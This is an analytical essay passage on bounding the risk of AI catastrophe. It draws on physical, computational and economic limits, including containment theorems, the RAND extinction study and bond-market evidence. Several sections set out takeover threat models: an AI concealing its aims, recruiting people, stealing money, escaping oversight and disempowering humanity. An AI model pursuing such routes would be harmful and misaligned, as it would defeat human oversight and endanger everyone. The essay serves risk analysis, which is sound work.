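Later accounts of the story included a probability of three in a million. *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, published by Inside Science, traces the figure to a 1959 magazine article by Pearl S. Buck, who had interviewed the physicist Arthur Compton. According to Buck, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of ignition had been higher than that. When the figure resurfaced in 1975, Bethe replied that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." The physics does imply this if the calculation is correct, so any probability above zero has to come from the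 chance that the calculation is wrong.

### Black holes from a particle collider

Some theories in which space has extra dimensions predict that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, could make microscopic black holes. Nearly all physicists expect such a black hole to evaporate almost instantly. If one didn't, it might sink into the Earth and slowly consume the planet.

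Giddings and Mangano examined this possibility in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008). For the Earth to be in danger, the theories of extra dimensions would have to be right, the theory of evaporation would have to be wrong, and the black holes would have to lose their electric charge by some unknown means. Giddings and Mangano thought this combination very unlikely, but they assumed that all three conditions held and asked what would happen next. In terms of the chain rule, they set the first three factors to 100% and relied entirely on the last one.

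An older argument for safety is that cosmic rays already hit the Earth with more energy than the collider can produce. Some of these collisions exceed 100 trillion electronvolts, compared with 14 trillion at the collider, and they have not destroyed the Earth. Giddings and Mangano found a gap in this argument. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving at nearly the speed of light, and if it had no charge it could pass straight through the Earth. One made in a collider might be slow enough to stay inside the Earth.

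They therefore turned to white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even the fast black holes. Cosmic rays have been hitting these stars for billions of years. If dangerous black holes were possible, the stars should have disappeared.

A black hole grows faster if the extra dimensions affect gravity out to a larger distance. Giddings and Mangano assumed the fastest possible growth inside the Earth and the slowest possible growth inside a dense star. If the distance is below about 20 nanometers, a black hole would need longer than the Sun's remaining lifetime to harm the Earth. If it is above about 1.5 nanometers, black holes would have destroyed white dwarfs long before the stars reached their observed ages of over a billion years. In the most extreme case, no white dwarf of about the Sun's mass would last longer than a few thousand years. Together, the two arguments leave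 no dangerous case, and both apply between about 1.5 and 20 nanometers.

The argument needed both the theory and the observations. We need a theory of growth to infer anything about the Earth from the ages of stars, but we can't use that theory to determine whether stable black holes exist. The stars are also better evidence than the Earth's own survival, because nobody would be here to notice if the Earth had been destroyed, but we could have found a sky without old white dwarfs.

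The result applies only up to a certain energy. When physicists proposed a collider of 100 trillion electronvolts, Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) repeated the analysis for it in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV collider*. A bound based on what today's AI can do would likewise need to be reanalyzed for each more capable system.

### Why these arguments worked

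In both cases, the physicists used laws that others had tested thoroughly in different settings. These laws also made it easier to cover every way the disaster could happen. A fire in the atmosphere has to gain more energy than it loses, whichever reactions feed it, so conservation of energy applies even to reactions nobody has listed. The rates of unlisted reactions could still matter, which is why Konopinski, Marvin and Teller looked at several reactions. The margins were in kilograms and years, so a skeptic could see how large a mistake would have to be to change the conclusion.

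The physicists also knew which assumptions were pessimistic. More fusion always makes igniting the atmosphere more likely, so they could safely overestimate it. With AI, it is often unclear which assumption is pessimistic. Assuming that future systems will be very capable makes an escape look easier, but it also makes AI look more useful for catching other AI systems. A cautious forecaster may have to calculate the risk with both high and low capabilities and use the higher result.

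### The energy cost of computing

One way to get an upper bound for AI would be to show that nobody could run a sufficiently powerful system. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer found a minimum energy cost for one part of computing. Erasing a bit of information releases at least

k × T × ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (which converts temperature into energy), T is the temperature in kelvins and ln 2 is about 0.69. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule is enough to erase about 350 billion billion bits.

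Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, can perform about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second on 16-bit numbers and draws 700 watts. Each operation therefore uses about 0.7 trillionths of a joule, enough to erase 250 million bits at Landauer's limit. If an operation had to erase only 16 bits, a chip at the limit could do about 15 million times as many operations with the same energy. Ordinary circuits erase far more than 16 bits per operation, so the realistic gap is smaller. But Landauer's limit applies only to erasure, and a computer that kept enough information to reverse every step could in principle use even less energy.

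Present chip technology will reach its limit much earlier. In 2023 Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated that it could become about 200 times as efficient as the chips of that time, measured in simpler 4-bit operations. The table shows how much computing a one-gigawatt data center could do in a year at each level of efficiency, along with two estimates of how much computing produced human intelligence. The operations differ in precision, so the comparison is rough.

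| | Operations |
|---|---|
| One human brain over 30 years | 10²⁴ |
| One gigawatt for a year, H100 chips | 4 × 10²⁸ |
| One gigawatt for a year, estimated limit of present chip technology | 1.5 × 10³² |
| One gigawatt for a year, Landauer's limit at 16 bits per operation | 7 × 10³⁵ |
| All animal brains over the course of evolution | 10⁴¹ |

Building AI by repeating the whole of evolution on a computer looks hopeless for now, because it would take all the world's electricity for about forty years, even at Landauer's limit with 16 erased bits per operation. But a forecaster can use this to bound the risk only if they believe that no method that uses less energy will work. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so a shortage of energy does not in principle prevent people from building a machine with human abilities. The supply of chips and electricity will constrain developers long before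 thermodynamics does.

### Brains and evolution as yardsticks

The two biological figures in the table come from attempts to forecast when AI would match people. In a 2020 report, Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough to do what a brain does, given the right software. He also considered estimates from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, a brain performs about 10²⁴ operations in thirty years (about 10⁹ seconds), the time a person takes to grow up and learn a profession.

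The evolutionary figure is an estimate of all the operations performed by nervous systems since the first ones appeared. If the animals alive at any one time perform about 10²⁵ operations a second in total, and this has gone on for somewhat more than 10¹⁶ seconds, the figure is around 10⁴¹ operations.

Ajeya Cotra, then Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, used these figures in a 2020 forecast, along with several estimates of the computation needed to train a neural network of roughly the brain's size. Cotra combined them with projections of spending, chip prices and improvements in algorithms, and got a median date of about 2050 for AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. In 2022 Cotra moved the median to about 2040.

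The lifetime figure soon proved too low for the methods of the time. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, released in 2023. That is twenty times the lifetime figure, and GPT-4 couldn't do most of a skilled professional's work. The evolutionary figure has been a worse guide to how much computation is needed. As of 2026, AI systems outperform most experts at parts of mathematics and programming, and no developer can have performed anywhere near 10⁴¹ operations. A thousand one-gigawatt data centers full of H100s would need more than two billion years to perform that many.

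These observations don't refute the forecast as a whole, because its estimates spanned 17 powers of ten, a range that would have included almost any outcome. The dates were easier to get wrong, and progress since 2020 makes the median of 2050 look late. Cotra had already moved away from that median by 2022.

An upper bound on the risk requires an amount of computing below which dangerous AI is impossible, and no known theory supplies one. The brain and evolution are examples only of how much computing was enough for human intelligence. They can support a claim that AI of human ability is possible with a given amount, though even this is uncertain, since evolution may have been lucky and observers exist only where it succeeded.

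A forecaster can still use a credence instead. Suppose someone is sure that nobody will use more than 10³⁵ operations to train an AI by 2070, and thinks there is a 5% chance that a system able to overpower humanity would need more than that. The probability of a catastrophe by 2070 that requires such a system is then at most 95%. This bound is valid but has little use, because hardly anyone's estimate is above 95%.

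### Theorems about containment

Logic sets another kind of limit. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will stop or run forever. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply this branch of mathematics to AI. They assume that a superintelligence could run any program, on input as complex as the state of the world. Strict containment would then require simulating the superintelligence to find out what it would do, which they conclude is infeasible in theory and in practice.

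Turing's theorem implies that no checker can tell, for every program, whether it will ever harm people. Suppose such a checker existed. Take a harmless program that may or may not stop, and write a second program that runs the first and then does something harmful if the first one stops. The second program is harmful exactly when the first one stops, so the checker could settle whether any such program stops. Turing proved that nothing can do this in every case.

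The theorem does not set a lower bound on the risk, because it only rules out a checker that is right about every possible program. A developer needs to be right about the one program that is about to run, and can choose to run only programs that are easy to check. The same theorem implies that no method can tell, for every possible autopilot program, whether it will ever crash a plane, yet engineers approve particular autopilots after designing them so that they can be analyzed.

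A checker can also be allowed to answer "don't know". If a developer can prove that ten of a thousand candidate systems are harmless, it can safely run those ten and discard the rest. No theorem rules this out, though the ten may not be useful. Nobody can currently prove anything close to "harmless" for large neural networks, because the networks are so large and harm is hard to define. Both obstacles would remain even if the halting problem were solvable.

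The oversight story of Cappelen and colleagues requires people to detect and disable dangerous systems reliably. Someone who took the theorem as proof that oversight must fail would double the moderate optimist's estimate of the risk, from 6.25% to 12.5%, because of programs that may never exist. There are good reasons to doubt oversight, including its dependence on fallible people and devices, but this theorem adds very little to them.

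The practical half of the argument deserves more weight. Predicting an AI's behavior by simulating it together with its surroundings could take more computing than running the AI, so full simulation is a poor safety test. This doesn't rule out containment, because developers can limit what a system can reach without predicting everything it would do.

### Could AI kill everyone?

The closest thing to the collider analysis for AI is a 2025 study by RAND, an American research organization known for its work on nuclear strategy. Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who proposed the study, worked on it with an engineer and a mathematician, and describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. The team tried to disprove their own hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous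 and widely spread.

The team considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, much as Giddings and Mangano assumed that stable black holes exist. They examined three familiar dangers: nuclear war, engineered disease and climate change.

The team judged nuclear weapons the least likely to cause extinction. They expected some people to survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. There are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. Like the argument about the atmosphere, this one relies on physical quantities, but predicting how societies would cope with the aftermath is far harder than predicting how hot air behaves.

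The team couldn't rule out disease as a cause of human extinction. Vermeer notes that a few thousand people might be enough for the species to recover, and that a pathogen killing 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000. Even one that killed 99.9999% would leave about 8,000. But the team thought that a deliberately designed and released pathogen might kill close enough to 100% of people to make extinction plausible. The main obstacle would be communities that isolated themselves, which an AI would have to reach in some other way.

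They also could not rule out climate change. They expected people to survive ordinary warming from carbon dioxide, if necessary by moving toward the poles. But other greenhouse gases are much more powerful, and a large enough hidden effort to produce them could make the whole planet uninhabitable.

Vermeer says extinction would be very hard to bring about, "though not completely out of the realm of possibility". So the study didn't confirm its starting hypothesis, and it gives no number. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) describes the result as showing that AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own. The word "currently" is important because people can give AI systems more access and authority at any time.

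The study is more useful for bounding the risk in another way. The team identified four things an AI would need in order to cause extinction:

- It would have to adopt extinction as an objective.
- It would have to control the physical systems that create the threat.
- It would have to persuade people to help it and to conceal what it was doing.
- It would have to keep going without people to maintain it, because finishing the job would take further action after society collapsed.

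The team concluded that an AI lacking any of the four would fail. If that is right, each is a necessary condition, so the probability of extinction is at most the probability of the least likely one. A forecaster who gives 10% to an AI ever adopting the objective, and higher figures to the other three, gets an upper bound of 10%.

The argument is weakest in its assumption that the conditions are necessary. The team derived them from three dangers that people already understand, and a system much more capable than people might find other ways to cause extinction. Extinction could also be a side effect. If AI systems kept expanding their factories and power plants until no farmland was left, people would die out even though no AI had that objective. A forecaster who thinks this is possible has to add its probability to the 10%.

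*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply posted on the forum LessWrong, calls the study's main conclusion "vastly overconfident" because the study leaves out much of what worries leading AI scientists. For example, an AI could steal money and hire people to do whatever it couldn't do itself. The reply also concedes that such scenarios are speculative, and that calculation would do little to prove or disprove them. Calculation could do more in the collider case because Giddings and Mangano could cover every possible value of one distance, whereas no comparable quantity covers every plan an intelligent opponent might think of.

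### Disempowerment has fewer physical obstacles

The RAND team considered only human extinction and deliberately excluded societal collapse. Their most reassuring findings depend on that choice. The last few thousand people would be hard to kill because they live in remote places and can isolate themselves. But they might survive a catastrophe and still have no say in what happens to the world afterward.

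Seizing control may not involve killing many people. Britain ruled India for generations by relying on Indian soldiers, clerks and taxpayers, although British residents were well under 1% of the population. An AI that took over might likewise depend on human workers for decades. It therefore wouldn't need to meet two of RAND's four conditions, wanting people dead and being able to manage without them. In gradual disempowerment, it might not need to deceive anyone either.

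Physical limits still apply to disempowerment, since AI needs chips, electricity and some way of acting on the world. But there is no known threshold, like one for air temperature or the number of warheads, below which people are certain to stay in charge.

The difference between extinction and disempowerment matters when the event includes both. Suppose a forecaster accepts most of RAND's reasoning and puts the probability of extinction by 2070 at no more than 2%, but puts the probability of permanent disempowerment without extinction at up to 15%. The upper bound for the combined event is then 17%. Even a physical argument that ruled out extinction completely would lower that bound only to 15%.

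## Using economic limits and market prices

AI developers could run short of chips, electricity, money or skilled staff long before they reach any limit set by thermodynamics. A forecaster who knows how much a shortage would slow them down can bound the probability of a catastrophe before a given date. Forecasters can also use bond prices, which depend on what investors expect over the next few decades.

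### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl described a limit on what a computer gains from extra processors. Some steps of a program have to run one after another, and extra processors don't speed those up. The same arithmetic applies to any process. Suppose a share f of the time goes on steps that a machine can take over. Even if the machine does them instantly, the other steps still take 1 − f of the original time, so the whole process becomes at most

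1/(1 − f)

times as fast. Automating 90% of the work makes it at most ten times as fast. If the machine is only ten times as fast as a person, the process still takes 10% + 9% = 19% of the original time, a speedup of 5.3.

Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, discusses how this applies to AI researchers. If they spent half their time on work other than writing code, and nothing could replace that work, even instant coding could at most double their output.

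The law also gives a minimum value for f when the speedup is known. If automation has made a process twice as fast, the automated steps must have taken at least half the original time. The limit on speedup holds only while f stays the same. If f rises from 90% to 99%, the maximum speedup rises from tenfold to a hundredfold.

### Economies with weak links

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) apply a similar idea to the whole US economy. In their model, production consists of many essential tasks. Even if the output of some tasks were unlimited, total output would remain finite because it is limited by the scarcest tasks, which they call weak links.

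How much weak links limit output depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At zero, tasks are needed in fixed proportions, like wheels and car bodies. Above one, enough of one task can make up for having none of another. Jones and Tonetti assume a value well below one.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives a model of AI research in which Amdahl's law is the case of zero elasticity of substitution between tasks. Suppose AI does a share f of research tasks in unlimited quantities, and human researchers move to the remaining tasks. Research output can then grow by a factor of at most (1/(1 − f))^(1/(1 − e)), where e is the elasticity. If f is 90%, the limit is 10 when e is zero and about 370 when e is 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses. Amdahl's tenfold limit is therefore an upper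 bound only if tasks must be done in fixed proportions.

Jones and Tonetti calibrated their model on US data since 1950. They estimate that 87% of the later growth in productivity would not have happened if businesses had automated no new tasks after that year. To find out which tasks businesses had automated and when, they asked ChatGPT, a step they call "heroic". They then simulated two scenarios. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, incomes in the model become infinite around 2060, though growth explodes only when machines take over the last weak links.

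Critics mostly dispute when that will happen. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *weak links and limits to economic growth*, notes that growth rises to 13% a year by 2040 in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, but expects at least 30% because automation will come sooner. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement to how seriously economists take bottlenecks. An earlier review, *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), judged explosive growth this century about as likely as not if automation is nearly complete.

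A forecaster can't use slow growth as evidence of safety, though. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring the dangers forward, because producing something requires every link to work, while breaking one link can be enough to do great harm. An AI that excels only at software could help someone hack the financial system or a virology laboratory decades before it sped up economic growth.

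### Whether computing limits AI research

If AI took over AI research, each improvement could speed up the next. Researchers call this a software-driven intelligence explosion if the acceleration sustains itself without additional chips or human researchers. The main economic objection is that researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a million AI researchers sharing today's chips might spend most of their time waiting for results.

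Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. From this, they estimate an elasticity of substitution of 2.58 between computing and labor. At that elasticity, more or better thinking could make up for a shortage of chips, for example through more carefully designed experiments.

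But as models grow, a realistic experiment needs more computing power. When Whitfill and Wu counted the experiments a company could run at close to the size of its best models, they estimated an elasticity of about zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. An explosion would still be possible if better algorithms made further improvements easier to find, but then human researchers could have caused one without AI, which they consider fairly implausible.

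The data can't show which version is right. They cover four companies and 27 company-years, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training, a ratio they took from a press report about OpenAI in 2024.

Tadepalli models whether AI labor can replace human labor fast enough for an explosion, leaving out experiments. AI must take over the remaining research tasks quickly, or people become the bottleneck. The compute needed to run AI must also fall, or a fixed stock of chips can't support enough AI researchers. For each requirement, Tadepalli estimates a rate of return, the number of times the relevant quantity doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, and both returns must exceed one for an explosion to occur.

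The return on taking over tasks is about 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22. The return on running costs is 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52, so it could easily be too low. An explosion happened in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. It never happened in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains, but it happened in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

A limit on experiments would lower the 49% figure. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also lists shortages of computing power for training new models and for running existing ones. But even a figure that accounted for all these limits would not be an upper bound on the chance of very fast progress, because developers keep buying more chips.

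### The acceleration at Anthropic

The best evidence on how much bottlenecks have slowed AI research so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Using an index that combines many benchmarks, METR estimated a speedup of 1.9 times, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI and was confident that faster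 growth in training computation had not caused it.

Progress was already fast in the earlier period. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that progress on its own version of the index accelerated by 90% in April 2024.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the redacted evidence included the analysis of bottlenecks.

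A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger speedup for the researchers. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). A model's abilities depend on its algorithms and on the computing power used to train it. If only the algorithms are improving faster, they must improve two to three times as fast to double the total. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and experiments. If the two matter equally, doubling the rate of discovery with the same experiments takes four times the labor, and tripling it takes nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra therefore guesses that AI has sped up Anthropic's researchers about tenfold, close to the twelvefold speedup that staff informally report.

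By Amdahl's law, a tenfold speedup would mean AI has accelerated steps that used to take at least 90% of researchers' time. Yet METR found that AI can't make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. Human work on those parts may still be the bottleneck.

*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) disputes how much of the acceleration is due to AI. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers get faster has a strong reason to buy them more computing power for experiments, and that allowing for this extra computing power reduces AI's share to less than half. If the rate of progress has risen from 1 to 1.9, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the increase by METR's estimate and less than 0.45 by Tadepalli's. If the lower figure is right, a shortage of chips would slow research more than METR's estimate implies.

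Either way, the result counts against using bottlenecks as a tight upper bound on speed. Mowshowitz notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. The result is weaker evidence about work without clear right answers, which benchmarks measure poorly.

### Electricity, chips, data and money

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that electricity would be the tightest limit on the size of a training run in 2030. It would allow about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, about 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 needed. The supply of chips and training data would allow several times more. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations on H100 chips would use five gigawatts for a year. Renting the chips at $2 an hour each would cost at least $110 billion.

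Developers may be able to pay for that. Todd (2026) calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In the part of 2026 he covers, it was growing eightfold a year.

Tenfold annual revenue growth has to end soon. A company with $50 billion in revenue that kept growing at that rate would exceed world output, a little over $100 trillion, in less than four years. Spending on chips can't grow faster than the world economy for long either, so the amount of computing available to AI developers will eventually grow much more slowly than it does now.

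This is harder to turn into a bound on risk, because the limits apply to the number of operations, and developers keep finding ways to get more from each one. Tadepalli reports that published estimates of how fast they do so differ by a factor of ten. If electricity ran short in 2030, a system that developers would otherwise have built in 2032 might arrive in 2040, or a better algorithm might make the shortage irrelevant.

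### Ten conditions for 2043

One of the most ambitious attempts to get an upper bound from economic limits is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), an entry in Open Philanthropy's 2023 essay contest. The paper estimates how likely it is that AI able to quickly learn nearly all valuable tasks, and do them at human cost or less, will be in large-scale use by 2043. The contest's judges put the probability between about 10% and 45%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders listed ten conditions and got 0.4%.

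| Condition, by 2043 | Probability, given the earlier ones |
|---|---|
| Developers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI can learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Industry makes cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity expands massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
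| AI itself doesn't cause a delay, for example by warning people to slow down | 90% |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail progress | 95% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

The probabilities of the last five conditions multiply to 38%, so the overall probability could be no higher even if all the technology were certain. The probability that war won't interfere is low partly because a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, or the resulting sanctions, could shut down most of the world's production of AI chips. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also think that a country about to be overtaken by a rival's AI might attack.

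They admit that multiplying ten probabilities is almost bound to give a low number, but deny committing the multiple-stage fallacy. They chose conditions general enough to cover different designs of AI, and they say they estimated each probability assuming the earlier conditions had been met. For example, they expect a world on its way to such AI to build chip factories much faster than today, but also to face a higher risk of war.

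By late 2026 the first three probabilities look too low. The lowest, 16% for running costs, starts from an estimate that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second. Even the bottom of that range is a thousand times the highest value Carlsmith considered plausible. At 10²⁰ operations a second, matching one worker would take 100,000 H100s and cost about $200,000 an hour. Companies now sell AI that does skilled programming for a tiny fraction of that. Learning has also been faster than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders feared, at least for work on a computer. Tadepalli cites METR's finding that the length of software and research tasks that leading models can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled every four to seven months.

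Replacing the first three figures with 95%, 80% and 80% raises the total from 0.4% to 6.3%. Raising all three to 100% gives 10.4%, the product of the other seven. The figure for chips and electricity probably needs to rise too. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought production would be easy to expand if AI needed about 100,000 silicon wafers and nearly impossible if it needed a billion, and cheaper AI makes the lower number more likely. Raising that figure to 80% as well increases the 10.4% limit to 18%. Progress in programming and mathematics is much weaker evidence about robots, and it is no evidence about war.

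None of these totals is an upper bound on the risk of catastrophe by 2043, because a catastrophe may not require all ten conditions. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders make the same distinction. Cost and robots matter if AI replaces people in most jobs and gradually takes over, but if a system designs one lethal virus, it hardly matters whether it costs $25 or $25,000 an hour to run, or whether it can also do physical work.

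### What interest rates imply

Investors have money at stake, so the prices they pay may be better evidence than forecasts made with nothing at stake. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) uses real interest rates (what lenders earn after inflation) as evidence. People who expect to be far richer in thirty years have little reason to save now, and people who expect to be dead by then have even less. If enough people expected either, borrowers would have to offer much higher rates to attract savings.

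In the simplest version of the theory, the real interest rate is

r = ρ + g/σ

Here ρ is people's impatience, g is the yearly growth of consumption, and σ measures how willing people are to move consumption from one year to another. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 1% a year gives a real rate of 2%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. A risk of extinction works like extra impatience, so a 3% yearly risk adds about three percentage points to the rate.

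In 2025, thirty-year inflation-protected US government bonds paid about 2.5% a year. If impatience accounts for 1% and ordinary growth for another 1%, that leaves 0.5% a year for the risk of extinction. Over thirty years, this comes to 1 − 0.995³⁰, or 14%. The 14% also has to include the chance of an economic explosion, since a bond's payout would be worth almost nothing to people who are already a hundred times richer.

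This bound depends heavily on setting both impatience and growth at 1%. If investors expected growth of 1.5%, growth and impatience would account for the whole 2.5%, and the implied risk of extinction would be zero. If we assume only that neither impatience nor growth is negative, extinction could account for the whole 2.5%, and the upper bound would be 53%.

Chow and colleagues also tested whether real interest rates follow expected growth, using inflation-protected bonds from several countries and forecasts of inflation and growth covering 89 countries. Real rates were higher where and when forecasters expected faster growth. But these data cover only ordinary growth, and no data exist on how bond markets behave when investors expect extinction.

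Even a correct calculation bounds only what investors believe. Chow and colleagues say in an earlier post that low rates on bonds of thirty to fifty years mean either that transformative AI is unlikely in that time or that investors are badly underestimating its likelihood. Normally, traders who spot such a mistake correct it by betting against it. Someone who expects extinction can bet by borrowing for thirty years at low rates, but can't collect any winnings after extinction. They profit only if other investors become frightened and rates rise while there is still time to spend the money. Otherwise they gain only a few years of higher spending, and banks limit how much anyone can borrow for that. Bond prices are therefore weaker evidence about extinction than about growth.

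Faster growth also might not raise interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes the abstract of a paper by the economist Caleb Maresca. In his model, AI that automates most human labor raises growth from 2% to 11% while the interest rate on safe assets falls to nearly zero.

Growth and interest rates can move in opposite directions. Suppose a worker has an even chance of becoming ten times as rich through AI or half as rich. The average outcome is more than five times today's wealth. But if the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to wealth, that dollar will be worth a tenth as much to the worker in the good case and twice as much in the bad one. The average is 1.05 times its value today, so the worker has slightly more reason to save. If most people are in this position, safe interest rates fall.

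Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth is "not really one thing". Chow and colleagues allow for one version of this problem. If AI creates new goods that people badly want, such as a treatment that adds decades of healthy life, money could stay valuable however rich everyone becomes. Fast growth would then not raise interest rates, but the prospect of extinction still would.

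Disempowerment is even harder to detect in bond prices. People who have lost control over their future may still collect interest, in which case investors have no reason to demand a higher rate in advance.

### Limits that hold until a date

Most economic limits affect how fast AI develops, so they can bound the probability of a catastrophe before a given date, but not the probability that one ever happens. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders themselves expect transformative AI to be substantially more likely after 2043.

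The table shows the difference for a catastrophe that requires a system able to overpower humanity. It assumes a 20% chance that such a system, once built, causes a catastrophe. The other figures are invented.

| | By 2043 | By 2070 | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody builds the system, without shortages | 40% | 70% | 95% |
| Upper bound on catastrophe | 8% | 14% | 19% |
| Somebody builds the system, with severe shortages | 10% | 50% | 95% |
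| Upper bound on catastrophe | 2% | 10% | 19% |

Shortages cut the bound for 2043 by three quarters and leave the eventual bound where it was.

An exception would be a permanent weak link, meaning a task that AI could never do but that its own chips and power plants depend on. AI couldn't outlast the people who do that task, so RAND's condition that an AI must be able to manage without human maintenance would never hold. This would limit the risk of extinction indefinitely, but not the risk of disempowerment, because people could keep doing the task under the AI's control. No one knows of such a task, and in Jones and Tonetti's faster simulation, machines take over the last task by about 2060.

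Delay can also lower the eventual risk if people use the time well. If ten more years of safety research reduced the 20% in the table to 15%, the eventual bound would fall from 19% to about 14%. That reduction would come from the research, so a forecaster would need separate evidence that the research would work.

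## Judging whether several arguments support each other

If a forecaster has several separate arguments that AI will cause a catastrophe, or several that it won't, together they can justify more confidence in that conclusion than any one of them would alone. But if they all rely on the same assumption, their agreement adds much less support, because they could all fail if that assumption is wrong.

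### Likelihood ratios

Bayes' theorem, the rule for combining evidence, uses odds. A probability of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is the probability of seeing it if a hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. The new odds of the hypothesis are the old odds multiplied by this ratio.

Suppose a forecaster gives catastrophe a 10% probability and then learns something that is three times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. The odds go from 1:9 to 3:9, or 25%. A second piece of evidence of the same strength raises the probability to 50%, and a third raises it to 75%. But the forecaster can multiply the odds by three each time only if the pieces of evidence are independent given that a catastrophe is coming, and also given that it isn't. If the second and third pieces are newspaper reports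 of the first, the probability should stay at 25%.

This kind of independence is conditional, unlike the ordinary kind. *Robustness and Independent Evidence* (Stegenga and Menon, 2017) borrows an example from Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, in which bacteria in the blood cause internal bleeding and inflammation of the lymph system. A person with one symptom is more likely than other people to have the other, so the symptoms aren't independent in the whole population. But among people who have the bacteria, having one symptom doesn't change the probability of having the other. If the same is true among people without the bacteria, a doctor can multiply the two symptoms' likelihood ratios.

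When the condition fails, two clues that each support a hypothesis can together count against it. In a murder case that Stegenga and Menon invented, half the suspects come from La Jolla, and the killer left behind a blond hair and some type A blood. Of the La Jolla suspects, 60% have blond hair and 60% have type A blood, compared with 40% for each among the other suspects. Either clue alone therefore raises the probability that the killer is from La Jolla from 50% to 60%, and multiplying their likelihood ratios would give 69%. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both features, compared with 40% of the others, so the two clues together lower the probability to 33%. Stegenga and Menon admit that the case is contrived and don't claim that such cases are common in science.

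### What independence has to mean

Early in the twentieth century, the physicist Jean Perrin argued that atoms exist, partly because thirteen different ways of measuring Avogadro's number (the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance) gave similar results. So many methods would be extremely unlikely to agree if there were no molecules to count.

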